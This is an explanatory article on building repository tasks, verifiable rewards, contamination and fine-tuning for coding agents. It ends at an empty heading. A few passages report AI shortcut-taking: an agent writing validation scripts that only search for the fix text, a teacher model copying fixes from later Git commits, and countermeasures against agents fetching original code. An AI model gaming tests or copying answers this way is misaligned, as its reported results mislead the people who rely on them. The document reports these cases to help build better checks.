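# Training software engineering agents with verifiable rewards and avoiding benchmark contamination

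## What a repository task is and how it is graded

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output and submits a change to the code. Developers usually train such agents in two stages. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce recorded examples of good work. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems itself, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages need thousands of programming problems, ideally with answers a computer can check. Most of these problems come from open-source projects on GitHub, a website that hosts public code.

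The benchmarks that measure the finished agents also come from GitHub. A high score may therefore mean that the model is good at fixing software, that the answers were in its training data, or that the tests behind the score are faulty. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a benchmark problem consists of.

### From bug report to task

A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their past versions. Users report bugs and request features by opening issues. A developer with a fix proposes edits in a pull request, which the maintainers merge into the code if they accept it.

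One such issue concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read QDP, a plain-text data format that people often write by hand, but its reader accepted commands only in capitals. A file containing the line `read serr 1 2` crashed it, although the QDP program itself accepts either case. A developer fixed this by changing two lines in one file, so that the pattern for recognising lines and the check for `NO`, which marks a missing value, both ignore case. The pull request also changed the project's tests.

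*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this pull request and 2,293 others into tasks, using a procedure that many later datasets follow. A script splits each pull request's edits into two patches, which are lists of lines to add and remove. Edits to files with "test" or "testing" in the path become the test patch, and the rest become the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. The task starts from the code as it was before the pull request. The problem statement is the text of the issue, plus any comments posted before the developer's first recorded change. Later comments are left out to keep the solution from leaking in.

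Then the tests run twice on the old code, once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that fail without the patch and pass with it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the bug is fixed. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that existing behavior still works. Jimenez and colleagues discarded any candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Across the whole benchmark, the median task has one fail-to-pass test, and the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51.

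A repository task consists of a snapshot of a code project, a written problem statement, and hidden tests that a proposed change must pass to count as a solution. The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average reference solution, or gold patch, changes only 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

### Grading

The agent gets the problem statement and the old code, but neither of the two patches. After the agent submits its own patch, a grading program installs a fresh copy of the old code, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A patch that does not apply scores zero, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

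Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, got the Astropy task wrong. It found the pattern for commands and changed it from capitals to lower case. The pattern then rejected commands in capitals instead of lower case, so files that used to load no longer would. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests.

A patch earns no partial credit. In one experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the gold patch edits. Of the 1,078 patches they sorted by outcome, 110 solved their task. Another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else, and these scored zero, as did the 436 that fixed nothing and also broke something.

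### Scaffolds and trajectories

In that experiment, Claude 2 received some files and wrote one patch in reply, rather than working as an agent. In the more realistic version, where a search algorithm picked the files, it solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. The same group's follow-up system, SWE-agent, let a model explore the project step by step and reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. That model was newer, so not all of the gain comes from the exploring.

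SWE-agent is an agent scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the output. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model produces an action and the scaffold returns an observation, until the model submits its patch. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, commands, outputs and final patch. Trajectories often reach 32,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), and both stages of training use them as data.

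Scaffolds differ in the tools and freedom they give the model. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent, which has special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, with mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a Bash command line. A third system, Agentless, replaces open-ended exploration with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores from 2.7% to 28.3% on the same 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a comparison of two models in different scaffolds is hard to interpret.

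### Pass@1 and pass@k

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A score or "resolve rate" on these benchmarks normally means pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, make a larger number of attempts n, count the number c that pass, and compute for each task

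pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures.

Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 of them pass. Pass@1 is then 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

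The two measures can differ widely. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. But a high pass@k helps a user only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which the user often can't do without the hidden tests. Pass@k is more useful for guiding training, because RL needs at least an occasional success to learn from.

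### The benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. More than a third come from the web framework Django. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited test files, which left about 11,400. Running the tests eliminated most of these.

These filters cannot determine whether a task is fair. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and discarded any task in which even one reviewer found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, with its best scaffold, scored 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the original SWE-bench. Verified became the field's standard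 benchmark and remained so until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of longer tasks. Their gold patches average 107 lines across four files, and human writers add a list of requirements to each problem statement. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 stay unpublished as a later check on whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. Held-out tasks are those that developers keep out of training and out of every choice they make during training. OpenAI recommended the public part of Pro as the replacement for Verified, while conceding that it "is not perfect".

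### Verifiable rewards

The program that grades a benchmark can also supply the reward, the score that RL needs for each attempt. For chatbots, the reward has commonly come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a checking function. The reward is a fixed positive number (10 in *Tulu 3*) if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* used this method for mathematics problems with known answers and for instructions where a program can check compliance. For code, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives pass/fail unit tests as the typical example.

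Code suits training with verifiable rewards because a computer can check what a program does far more reliably than it can judge what the program looks like. Many different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues argued that comparison with a reference solution cannot account for them all. In their experiments, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with the reference. Tests avoid this problem by checking the program's behaviour. For one Django task in SWE-bench, the reference solution, or gold patch, reorganises much of a function, but a small model, SWE-Llama, passed the tests with a much shorter edit. Many open-source projects already have tests because developers write them for their own purposes.

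The reward depends on whether the tests pass, which is not quite the same as whether the patch is correct. Tests can reject a correct patch (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). These errors distort benchmark scores, and when they occur in training, the model learns from them.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks, their answers or close variants of them. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam, because even if they don't memorise the answers, they will do better than students who never saw them.

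With repository tasks, this can happen in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and code. The fix to the QDP reader is now part of Astropy, so anyone who collects a later copy of the library for training data will probably also collect the gold patch and the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues point out that widely used repositories with permissive licences are especially likely to be included in such data. In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand to avoid this difficulty, because GitHub already held solutions to so many existing problems. SWE-bench lacks that protection because it uses existing repositories to make its tasks realistic.

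Contamination can also happen later, through the training tasks. The procedure that turns pull requests into benchmark tasks works just as well for training tasks, and the same people often make both. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, came with 1,632 benchmark tasks, another 4,723 tasks for RL, and the full pipeline for producing more. Nothing in the procedure prevents the same pull request from appearing in both sets, or each set from getting one of two pull requests that fix nearly the same bug in the same file a month apart.

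Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem. Along with the benchmark, they released 19,000 training examples gathered in much the same way but from 37 other repositories, so that no project appeared in both sets. This prevents overlap with the training data they collected, but not with pretraining data. The SWE-Llama models they trained on those examples started from CodeLlama, which had already learned from a large body of public code.

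## Collecting training tasks at scale

SWE-bench came with 19,000 training examples that contain issues and gold patches but, as Jain, Singh and colleagues point out in *R2E-Gym* (2025), no environments for running the projects' tests. A model can imitate these examples, but computing a test-based reward requires a working installation of each project at the right point in its history. In the early datasets, people often built these installations by hand. SWE-Gym, an early training set with working environments, has only 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories. Some groups have since automated the installation so that they can mine far more pull requests, and others create new tasks from code that already runs.

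### Mining pull requests

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the mining route. The team at the cloud company Nebius started with 29.5 million pull requests from GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. They copied whole repositories and read the patches from the project histories, which avoids GitHub's limits on automated requests. As in SWE-bench, they kept merged pull requests that changed tests and resolved an issue, and split each one into a test patch and a gold patch. They also required the projects to have permissive licences.

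The next filter required repositories in major languages such as Python, Java and Go to have at least 25 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and 15 closed issues. This kept about 80% of the candidate tasks while removing about 80% of the repositories that someone would have to install, because a few large projects supply most of the tasks. Repositories in rarer languages needed only 10 stars and one closed issue.

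| Stage | Pull requests left | Share kept | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Links to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Repository popular and active enough | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
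| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. The final set covers 20 languages. Python and Go are the most common, each with about a fifth of the tasks. The median gold patch changes 34 lines in three files.

Three stages cause nearly all of the loss. Seven in ten pull requests don't touch a test, which leaves nothing to grade a solution with. Nine in ten of the rest don't link to an issue, so they lack a problem statement from someone who hadn't yet seen the fix. Both losses reflect how developers work. The third, from 583,809 candidates to 41,349, is more of an engineering problem, because only about one repository in five produced any working tasks. Those repositories average 10 tasks each, compared with 27 candidates per repository before this stage, which suggests that many pull requests also failed in projects that the pipeline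 could install.

### An agent that installs software

Each task runs in a Docker container, which packages the project with everything it depends on so that tests behave the same way on any machine. For every programming language, a model writes the build instructions for a base image with the compiler and common tools. An agent then installs each repository on top of that image, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The agent reads the project's documentation and build files, tries to install the dependencies, looks at the errors and tries again until the tests run. It then writes a short file listing the installation commands that worked and the commands that start the tests.

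Small mistakes here can spoil the grading. Tests in C and C++ run a compiled program, so the agent must add a step to rebuild it after the fix. Otherwise, the tests would run the old program and the gold patch would appear to do nothing. In Scala, the order and names of the tests in the printed output can change between runs, so the agent asks for structured reports instead. Once the tests run, a model writes a small repository-specific parser that turns the output into a list of passes, failures and skips.

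The agent does all this once per repository, on the version for the newest task, and the pipeline reuses the commands for older tasks. This saves compute, but the project may have needed different tools or dependencies a few years earlier. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that trying several versions of each repository would recover more tasks.

An experiment on 103 tasks from existing benchmarks measured what the agent contributes. Each task came from a different repository, for which people had already written installation instructions. An automatic installation counted as a success only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. A fixed sequence of model calls (read some files, write the commands, revise them after errors) succeeded 12.1% of the time, and ten attempts raised that only to 15.7%. The agent, with the same model, reached up to 27.1% in one attempt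 and 62.7% in ten. Even Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model, did better as an agent (17.4%) than the larger model did in the fixed sequence.

In the real run, each repository got a single attempt. The setup agent made about 535,000 model calls, which would cost about $1,900 at commercial prices, or nine cents per repository. Ten attempts each would have cost about $19,000, so the low yield is partly the result of a budget choice. Some repositories would fail however many times the agent tried, such as those that need a password for a private package registry.

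Computing is the larger expense. The pipeline built 583,809 containers at an average of 2.7 minutes each, or about 26,400 machine-hours in total. The images for the tasks it kept take up 26 TiB, or about 0.9 GB per task.

### Running the tests and filtering unclear issues

Like SWE-bench, the pipeline looks for fail-to-pass tests, running each project's full test suite. This takes longer than running only the tests that the pull request changed, but it catches patches that break something elsewhere. Some tests pass or fail unpredictably, for instance because they depend on timing, and using them in RL would make the agent's reward partly random. The team therefore repeated the runs three times and dropped the 970 tasks whose results changed.

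A real issue can make a poor problem statement because the agent, unlike a maintainer, can't ask the reporter what they meant. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) score each issue on the scale that OpenAI's reviewers used for SWE-bench Verified, from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). A task is kept only if all three models rate its issue as adequate.

Badertdinov and colleagues tested their judges on the 1,699 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had scored. Precision here is the share of flagged issues that the reviewers also rated vague, and recall is the share of all vague issues that the judge flags. (Only this reading fits the paper's accuracy figures.) With a prompt based on the reviewers' own instructions, a judge had 75% precision and 24% recall. When the prompt also included the gold patch and the tests, precision rose to 83% and recall fell to 10%. The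 team chose this second prompt because they prioritized precision. The judge therefore rarely discards a good task, but it misses most of the vague ones.

A consensus of three judges had 88% precision but only 6% recall. Such low recall implies that all three had to call an issue vague before it counted. The pipeline instead removes a task if even one judge objects, so it should catch more vague issues. At 6% recall, the filter would have removed about 3% of the tasks. This stage removed 20%, though it removed some of those for containing sensitive information. The paper gives no recall figure for the pipeline's rule.

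Another model then labels each task as clean (A) or as having one of seven defects (B1 to B7). For example, the tests may require a function name that isn't in the issue, or the issue may depend on information behind a link. In samples with similar languages and patch sizes, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the A tasks and 4% of the B tasks within three attempts. Developers can therefore use the labels to select cleaner tasks for training.

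However, tasks labelled A can still be defective. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) applied the V2 method to pull requests in 13 less common languages and kept only the A tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then inspected the 364 remaining tasks and found problems in 328, mostly hidden tests that depended on undocumented names or exact outputs, or tests that didn't check required behaviour. Luna may be too strict, since a panel of three models that included it rejected half of the 14 tasks that human engineers had approved. But the engineers had found defects in 51 of the 65 tasks they examined, so the true defect rate is probably still high.

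Dobrovolskii and colleagues argue for repairing such tasks instead of discarding them. Their pipeline rewrites faulty tests and adds missing details to the problem statements. It produced 202 benchmark tasks from the same 3,261 candidates. Only 68 of these 202 would have remained under the V2 route.

### Pull requests without issues

Nine in ten pull requests are lost because they have no linked issue, but this loss is avoidable if a model writes the problem statement. Badertdinov and colleagues reused the commands from repositories they had already installed and added more than 120,000 tasks from such pull requests. The model sees the pull request's description and patch, and must explain the problem without mentioning file names, code symbols or algorithms.

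A model that has seen the solution may give it away in the problem statement it writes. To check for this, the team generated statements for 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro, and a model judge compared them with the benchmark's own statements. It found some leakage in 117 (23.0%) and the explicit solution in 12 (2.4%). This test is fairly lenient because SWE-Bench Pro's statements list requirements and interfaces that an ordinary issue wouldn't include, so a generated statement could contain the same details and still count as clean. The team describes the extra tasks as a larger but lower-confidence resource. They come with installation instructions, while the 32,079 main tasks come with finished containers.

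### A separate setup for every pull request

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collection of 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, which the team calls "million-scale" and which is 25 times the size of V2's main set. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Zhejiang University, started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them down to about a million. Their agent turned 75.9% of these into working tasks, or 717,122, while V2 kept 7% at the corresponding stage. The other 90,571 tasks came from pull requests without issues.

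Part of the difference is that SWE-Universe puts more effort into each pull request. Its agent sets up each one separately and can check its own work using two commands that switch the code between its buggy and fixed states. If the result fails validation, the agent receives that feedback and tries again, which raised the success rate on one set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. Running an agent a million times is expensive, so SWE-Universe trained a smaller model for the job. On a test with 320 pull requests, it succeeded 78.4% of the time, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (77.8%).

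The other part is a looser definition of success. V2 compares the results of the full test suite before and after the fix. In SWE-Universe, the agent writes a script, 28 lines long on average, that must fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The script can call the project's existing tests, or the agent can write new ones if those are hard to start. The script doesn't have to check that the rest of the project still works.

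A script can also satisfy the rule without running any code. If it searches the source file for the text of the fix, it will fail before the fix and pass after it. A model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that only search for text. In the test with 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote such scripts for about 7% of them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still have vague statements, faulty environments or mismatched tests. They checked a model's ratings against human labels, found 79% agreement, and then had it rate the tasks. By its ratings, their quality was about equal to that of the first SWE-rebench, an earlier Python dataset from Nebius. All 807,693 tasks passed an automatic check, but many may be flawed. They are still useful for training. One Qwen model rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified after learning from 500,000 successful trajectories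 on these tasks, though the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller, cleaner set would have done as well.

### Inserting bugs into working code

Mining starts with a fix and then has to recreate the environment around it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by installing the current version of a project once and then breaking it hundreds of times. An agent installs the project and a person checks the installation, which takes about seven minutes per repository. Software then generates candidate bugs, and the pipeline keeps each one that makes at least one passing test fail. Those tests become the fail-to-pass tests, and the original code is the solution.

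This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. The table lists the ways of making bugs, and its last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, after training on at most 507 trajectories from tasks with bugs made that way.

| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits a function to add a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
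| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code, e.g. deletes a condition or swaps an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a real pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A program combines several of the bugs above | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 | not tested |

Bugs made by undoing real pull requests gave the best score, but the error margins are nearly two points, so they were not clearly better than rewritten functions or automatic alterations. Only the bugs that a model inserted on request did clearly worse. These bugs change a median of only 3 lines, compared with 24 for rewritten functions. The mistakes a model makes when rewriting a function are also accidental, which may be closer to how real bugs arise.

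A model also writes the issue, based on the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. Yang and colleagues compared these generated issues with other issue texts for the same 600 tasks. The model trained on generated issues scored 7.7%, compared with 7.8% for the original human issues, 6.4% for a fixed template and 7.3% for issues with the failing test pasted in. After training on the pasted tests, the model tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark runs, compared with 379 after training on generated issues.

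The whole dataset cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. The $1,360 includes written issues for only 10,000 of the bugs, and writing the rest would cost about $1,000 more. Because all tasks from one repository share a container, the environments take up 295 GB. Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks with a container each, as in SWE-bench, would need 50 to 150 TB.

### Generating tasks from commits

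Jain and colleagues build tasks from commits, the individual recorded changes to a repository, which are far more numerous than pull requests with linked issues. They select small changes, with at most five edited files and 100 edited lines outside the tests, and use a model to screen out uninteresting ones. They take the fail-to-pass tests from the commit if it includes tests, and otherwise have a model write them with access to the gold patch. A model then writes an issue from the commit message, the patch and the test results before and after the change. Installing old versions of a repository was still partly manual and involved trying combinations of package versions until one worked.

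The instructions forbid the model from revealing the solution, but it is hard to describe a bug from its fix without hinting at the cause. One sample issue in the paper, about an image library that fails to optimise thumbnails, has a title that begins "Calling `load()` Before `draft()`", which strongly suggests swapping the two calls. A user would more likely have complained that thumbnails were slow.

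The method produced 8,135 tasks. Jain and colleagues then removed the projects that also appear in SWE-bench, which left 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories for training.

### Generating whole repositories

Fixing a bug usually takes a few dozen lines, but *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) presents 4,818 tasks in which the agent gets documentation and has to write the entire project from scratch. The score is the share of the original project's tests that pass, because even strong agents rarely pass them all.

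Few projects have documentation complete enough for this, so models write it. They divide the project into its main capabilities and run the tests to see which functions the tests reach. The documentation must describe every function that the tests call directly, including its name and location, since a correct program with different names would fail the tests. It also covers indirectly used functions that affect visible behaviour, but leaves out internal ones so that the agent solving the task can design its own. For each capability, one agent drafts a chapter, another looks for gaps using an automatically generated list of missing functions, and a third repairs the text. Zhao and colleagues accept a project only if at least 90% of its tests pass and the tests exercise more than half of its code. On average, the tests exercise 85.5% of the code.

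An agent with a command line could download the original project. To prevent this, the pipeline deletes the source code, cached packages and version history, and blocks commands that would fetch the project. A model also checks the trajectories for workarounds. These measures can't stop the agent from recalling a popular library it saw in pretraining.

Training on these tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 5.8% to 47.2% on a benchmark of 50 similar tasks. Training on ordinary issue-fixing tasks had brought the same model to 29.2%. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained much less, rising from 43.8% to 50.0%.

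*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, which produced 10,159 tasks of this type and also lets an agent revise the original project, the documentation and the tests together. The agent tries to increase a score

Q = A × C × S

where A is 1 if the original code passes everything and an empty workspace scores zero, and 0 otherwise. C measures how connected the project is. It equals R/N², where N is the number of functions and R is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls (each function also counts as reaching itself). S measures size, as log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of direct dependencies) − 2, so a project with 10,000 lines and nine dependencies has S = 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. All of this takes seconds to compute, whereas finding out how hard a task is by having a model attempt it means a long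 and expensive run. In a sample of 500 repositories, up to three rounds of repair raised the share that became valid tasks from 33.8% to 69.4%.

### How mined and manufactured tasks compare

Inserting bugs takes by far the least storage. SWE-smith has more tasks than V2's main set in about a hundredth of the space, because V2 needs a snapshot of the project for every fix. But mining covers many more repositories (3,617 against 128), and variety also matters. Yang and colleagues found that, with the number of trajectories fixed at 700, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories.

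Inserted bugs also have an advantage in test quality. The tests that come with a pull request often check new functions, whose names the agent has to guess if the issue doesn't give them. An inserted bug breaks tests for functions that already exist, so the agent can find their names in the code. But SWE-smith can only use bugs that the existing tests detect. Tests that a model writes after seeing the gold patch, as in R2E-Gym, may check incidental details of that patch.

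The risk of benchmark overlap depends mostly on which repositories the tasks come from. Yang and colleagues excluded all 12 SWE-bench repositories, as Jain and colleagues did for training, but V2's published funnel doesn't include this step. Manufactured tasks can also have answers that are already public. The solution to an inserted bug is the project's original code, so a model that remembers the file can restore it without working out what went wrong. RepoFactory's revised projects should be harder to recall, at least in the parts that the agent changed.

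Mined tasks are more realistic than synthetic ones. Badertdinov and colleagues argue that synthetic data may lack the noise and ambiguity of real reports, and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) finds that synthetic bugs also differ from real ones, with those in SWE-smith covering a less balanced range of types. Its remedy is to train a model on reversed historical fixes, so that the model learns to insert the kinds of bugs developers make.

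It is less clear that realism improves training. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from real issues and another on 400 from synthetic ones, and the two scored 28.0% and 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of one task in 500. Makers of synthetic datasets ran both this comparison and the similar one in SWE-smith, and both started with weak models.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* makes a more recent comparison with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It collected trajectories on several public datasets with the same teacher model, cleaned them in the same way, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 11,000 trajectories from each dataset. The dataset it calls R2E is presumably R2E-Gym.

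| Training data | Type of task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 65.8% | 42.4% | 59.7% |
| SWE-rebench | Mined | 68.8% | 42.0% | 59.0% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Mined | 62.4% | 36.8% | 54.0% |
| R2E | Generated | 62.0% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| SWE-smith | Mostly inserted bugs | 59.4% | 39.0% | 55.3% |
| RepoFactory | Whole repositories | 72.2% | 47.6% | 61.0% |

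Most of the datasets made the model worse. Two other mined sets, OpenSWE and ScaleSWE, also lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified, to 64.6% and 56.2%. Neither mined nor manufactured bug fixes were consistently better, and the only dataset that helped on all three benchmarks consists of much larger tasks. The comparison comes from RepoFactory itself and covers only one model and supervised fine-tuning. Badertdinov and colleagues built V2 mainly for RL, but they have not published an RL run on it.

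## Supervised fine-tuning on recorded agent runs

To show a model how to solve a set of tasks, developers record a stronger model, the teacher, as it works through them in an agent scaffold. They then fine-tune the weaker model, the student, to reproduce what the teacher did. Researchers call this distillation.

### Rejection sampling

Teachers often fail, and developers usually don't want the student to copy failed work. The standard remedy is rejection sampling:

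1. The teacher attempts each task, often several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. The hidden tests grade each final patch.
3. The developers discard every trajectory whose patch failed.
4. The student trains on the rest.

Filtering recorded runs can discard most of the data. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 6,000 trajectories, mostly from GPT-4o and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept 491.

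Some bad runs survive the filter, because a wrong patch can pass the tests and a teacher model can cheat. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found their teacher looking up fixes in the project's Git history, which still contained later commits, so they removed those commits before collecting their data. The same shortcut can inflate benchmark scores. Their 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified when the later commits were available and 52.6% when they weren't.

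### Which tokens the student learns

The student learns by predicting the teacher's actions one token at a time. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, give the usual loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

L(θ) = − Σ_τ Σ_t Σ_j log p_θ(a_{t,j} | h_t, a_{t,<j})

The sums run over the trajectories τ, the steps t in each trajectory, and the tokens j in the agent's action at that step. Here a_{t,j} is the token the teacher wrote, a_{t,<j} is the part of the action before it, and h_t is everything before the step, including the task and all earlier outputs. The student, with weights θ, gives the teacher's token probability p_θ. If a command has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the command adds 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 to the loss. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

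The loss counts only the agent's own tokens. In this invented trajectory, the task is to fix a function that crashes on an empty list:

| Text in the trajectory | Source | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| `mean([])` crashes. It should return `None`. | Problem statement | No |
| I'll read the function first. `cat stats.py` | Agent | Yes |
| `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | Tool output | No |
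| The length is zero, so I'll check for an empty list. (edits the file) | Agent | Yes |
| File saved. | Tool output | No |
| Now I'll run the tests. `pytest test_stats.py` | Agent | Yes |
| `3 passed` | Tool output | No |
| `submit` | Agent | Yes |

Loss masking excludes tool outputs from the training loss but keeps them in the context. The student should learn to run `pytest` after an edit, but it doesn't need to predict `3 passed`, because the computer will supply the real result. If tool outputs counted toward the loss, much of the training would go into predicting the contents of files and logs, and the student might learn to make up test results instead of waiting for them. The outputs stay in the context because the right edit depends on what the file contains.

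### SWE-Gym

SWE-Gym was the first public training set to combine real GitHub issues with working test environments. Building its 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 491 successful trajectories, using the OpenHands scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the score of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and that of the smallest, with 7 billion, rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 19 points, but the largest gain in its results tables is 13.6 points.

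The best-known SWE-Gym result, 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified, uses a second model as a verifier. Pan and colleagues trained the verifier on equal numbers of successful and failed trajectories to predict whether a run had solved its task. The agent then made 16 attempts at each benchmark task, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier picked an incorrect patch over a correct one on 10.8% of tasks. The 32.0% isn't comparable to pass@1 scores because it takes 16 runs per task.

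A model can also be trained on its own successful runs, but this worked poorly. Pan and colleagues had the fine-tuned 32B model attempt the training tasks, added its 868 successful runs to the original 491, and trained the base model again. The resulting model scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, down from 15.3%. In a more restrictive scaffold, two rounds of self-training raised a 7B model from 7% to 10% and a 32B model only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

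### SWE-Next

In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the tasks and the recorded runs. They mined merged pull requests from 3,971 Python repositories, none of which are in SWE-bench. Only 2,308 of the 102,582 candidates made at least one failing test pass without breaking a passing one. Pull requests from the same project and quarter share an environment, so all the environments fit in 639 GB.

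The teacher models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. The scaffold accepted a submission only after the agent had changed some code and run at least one test command, and the prompt didn't specify which tests would determine success. Of 8,454 trajectories, 72.6% succeeded, and Liang and colleagues selected 3,693 for training. They deliberately included runs in which a test failed partway through and the agent then repaired its patch.

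The table compares Qwen2.5-Coder students trained on different datasets, by their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Trajectories | 7B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 | 15.2% | – |
| SWE-Next | 3,700 | 17.4% | 30.0% |

SWE-Next's teachers were newer than R2E-Gym's, which could explain its lead. To check this, Liang and colleagues trained one 7B student on each dataset, using 400 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet each time. The SWE-Next student scored 8.2% and the R2E-Gym student 7.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500. On SWE-bench Lite the difference was five tasks in 300. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from their data and not from stronger teachers, but these differences are too small to confirm that.

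### SERA and training without tests

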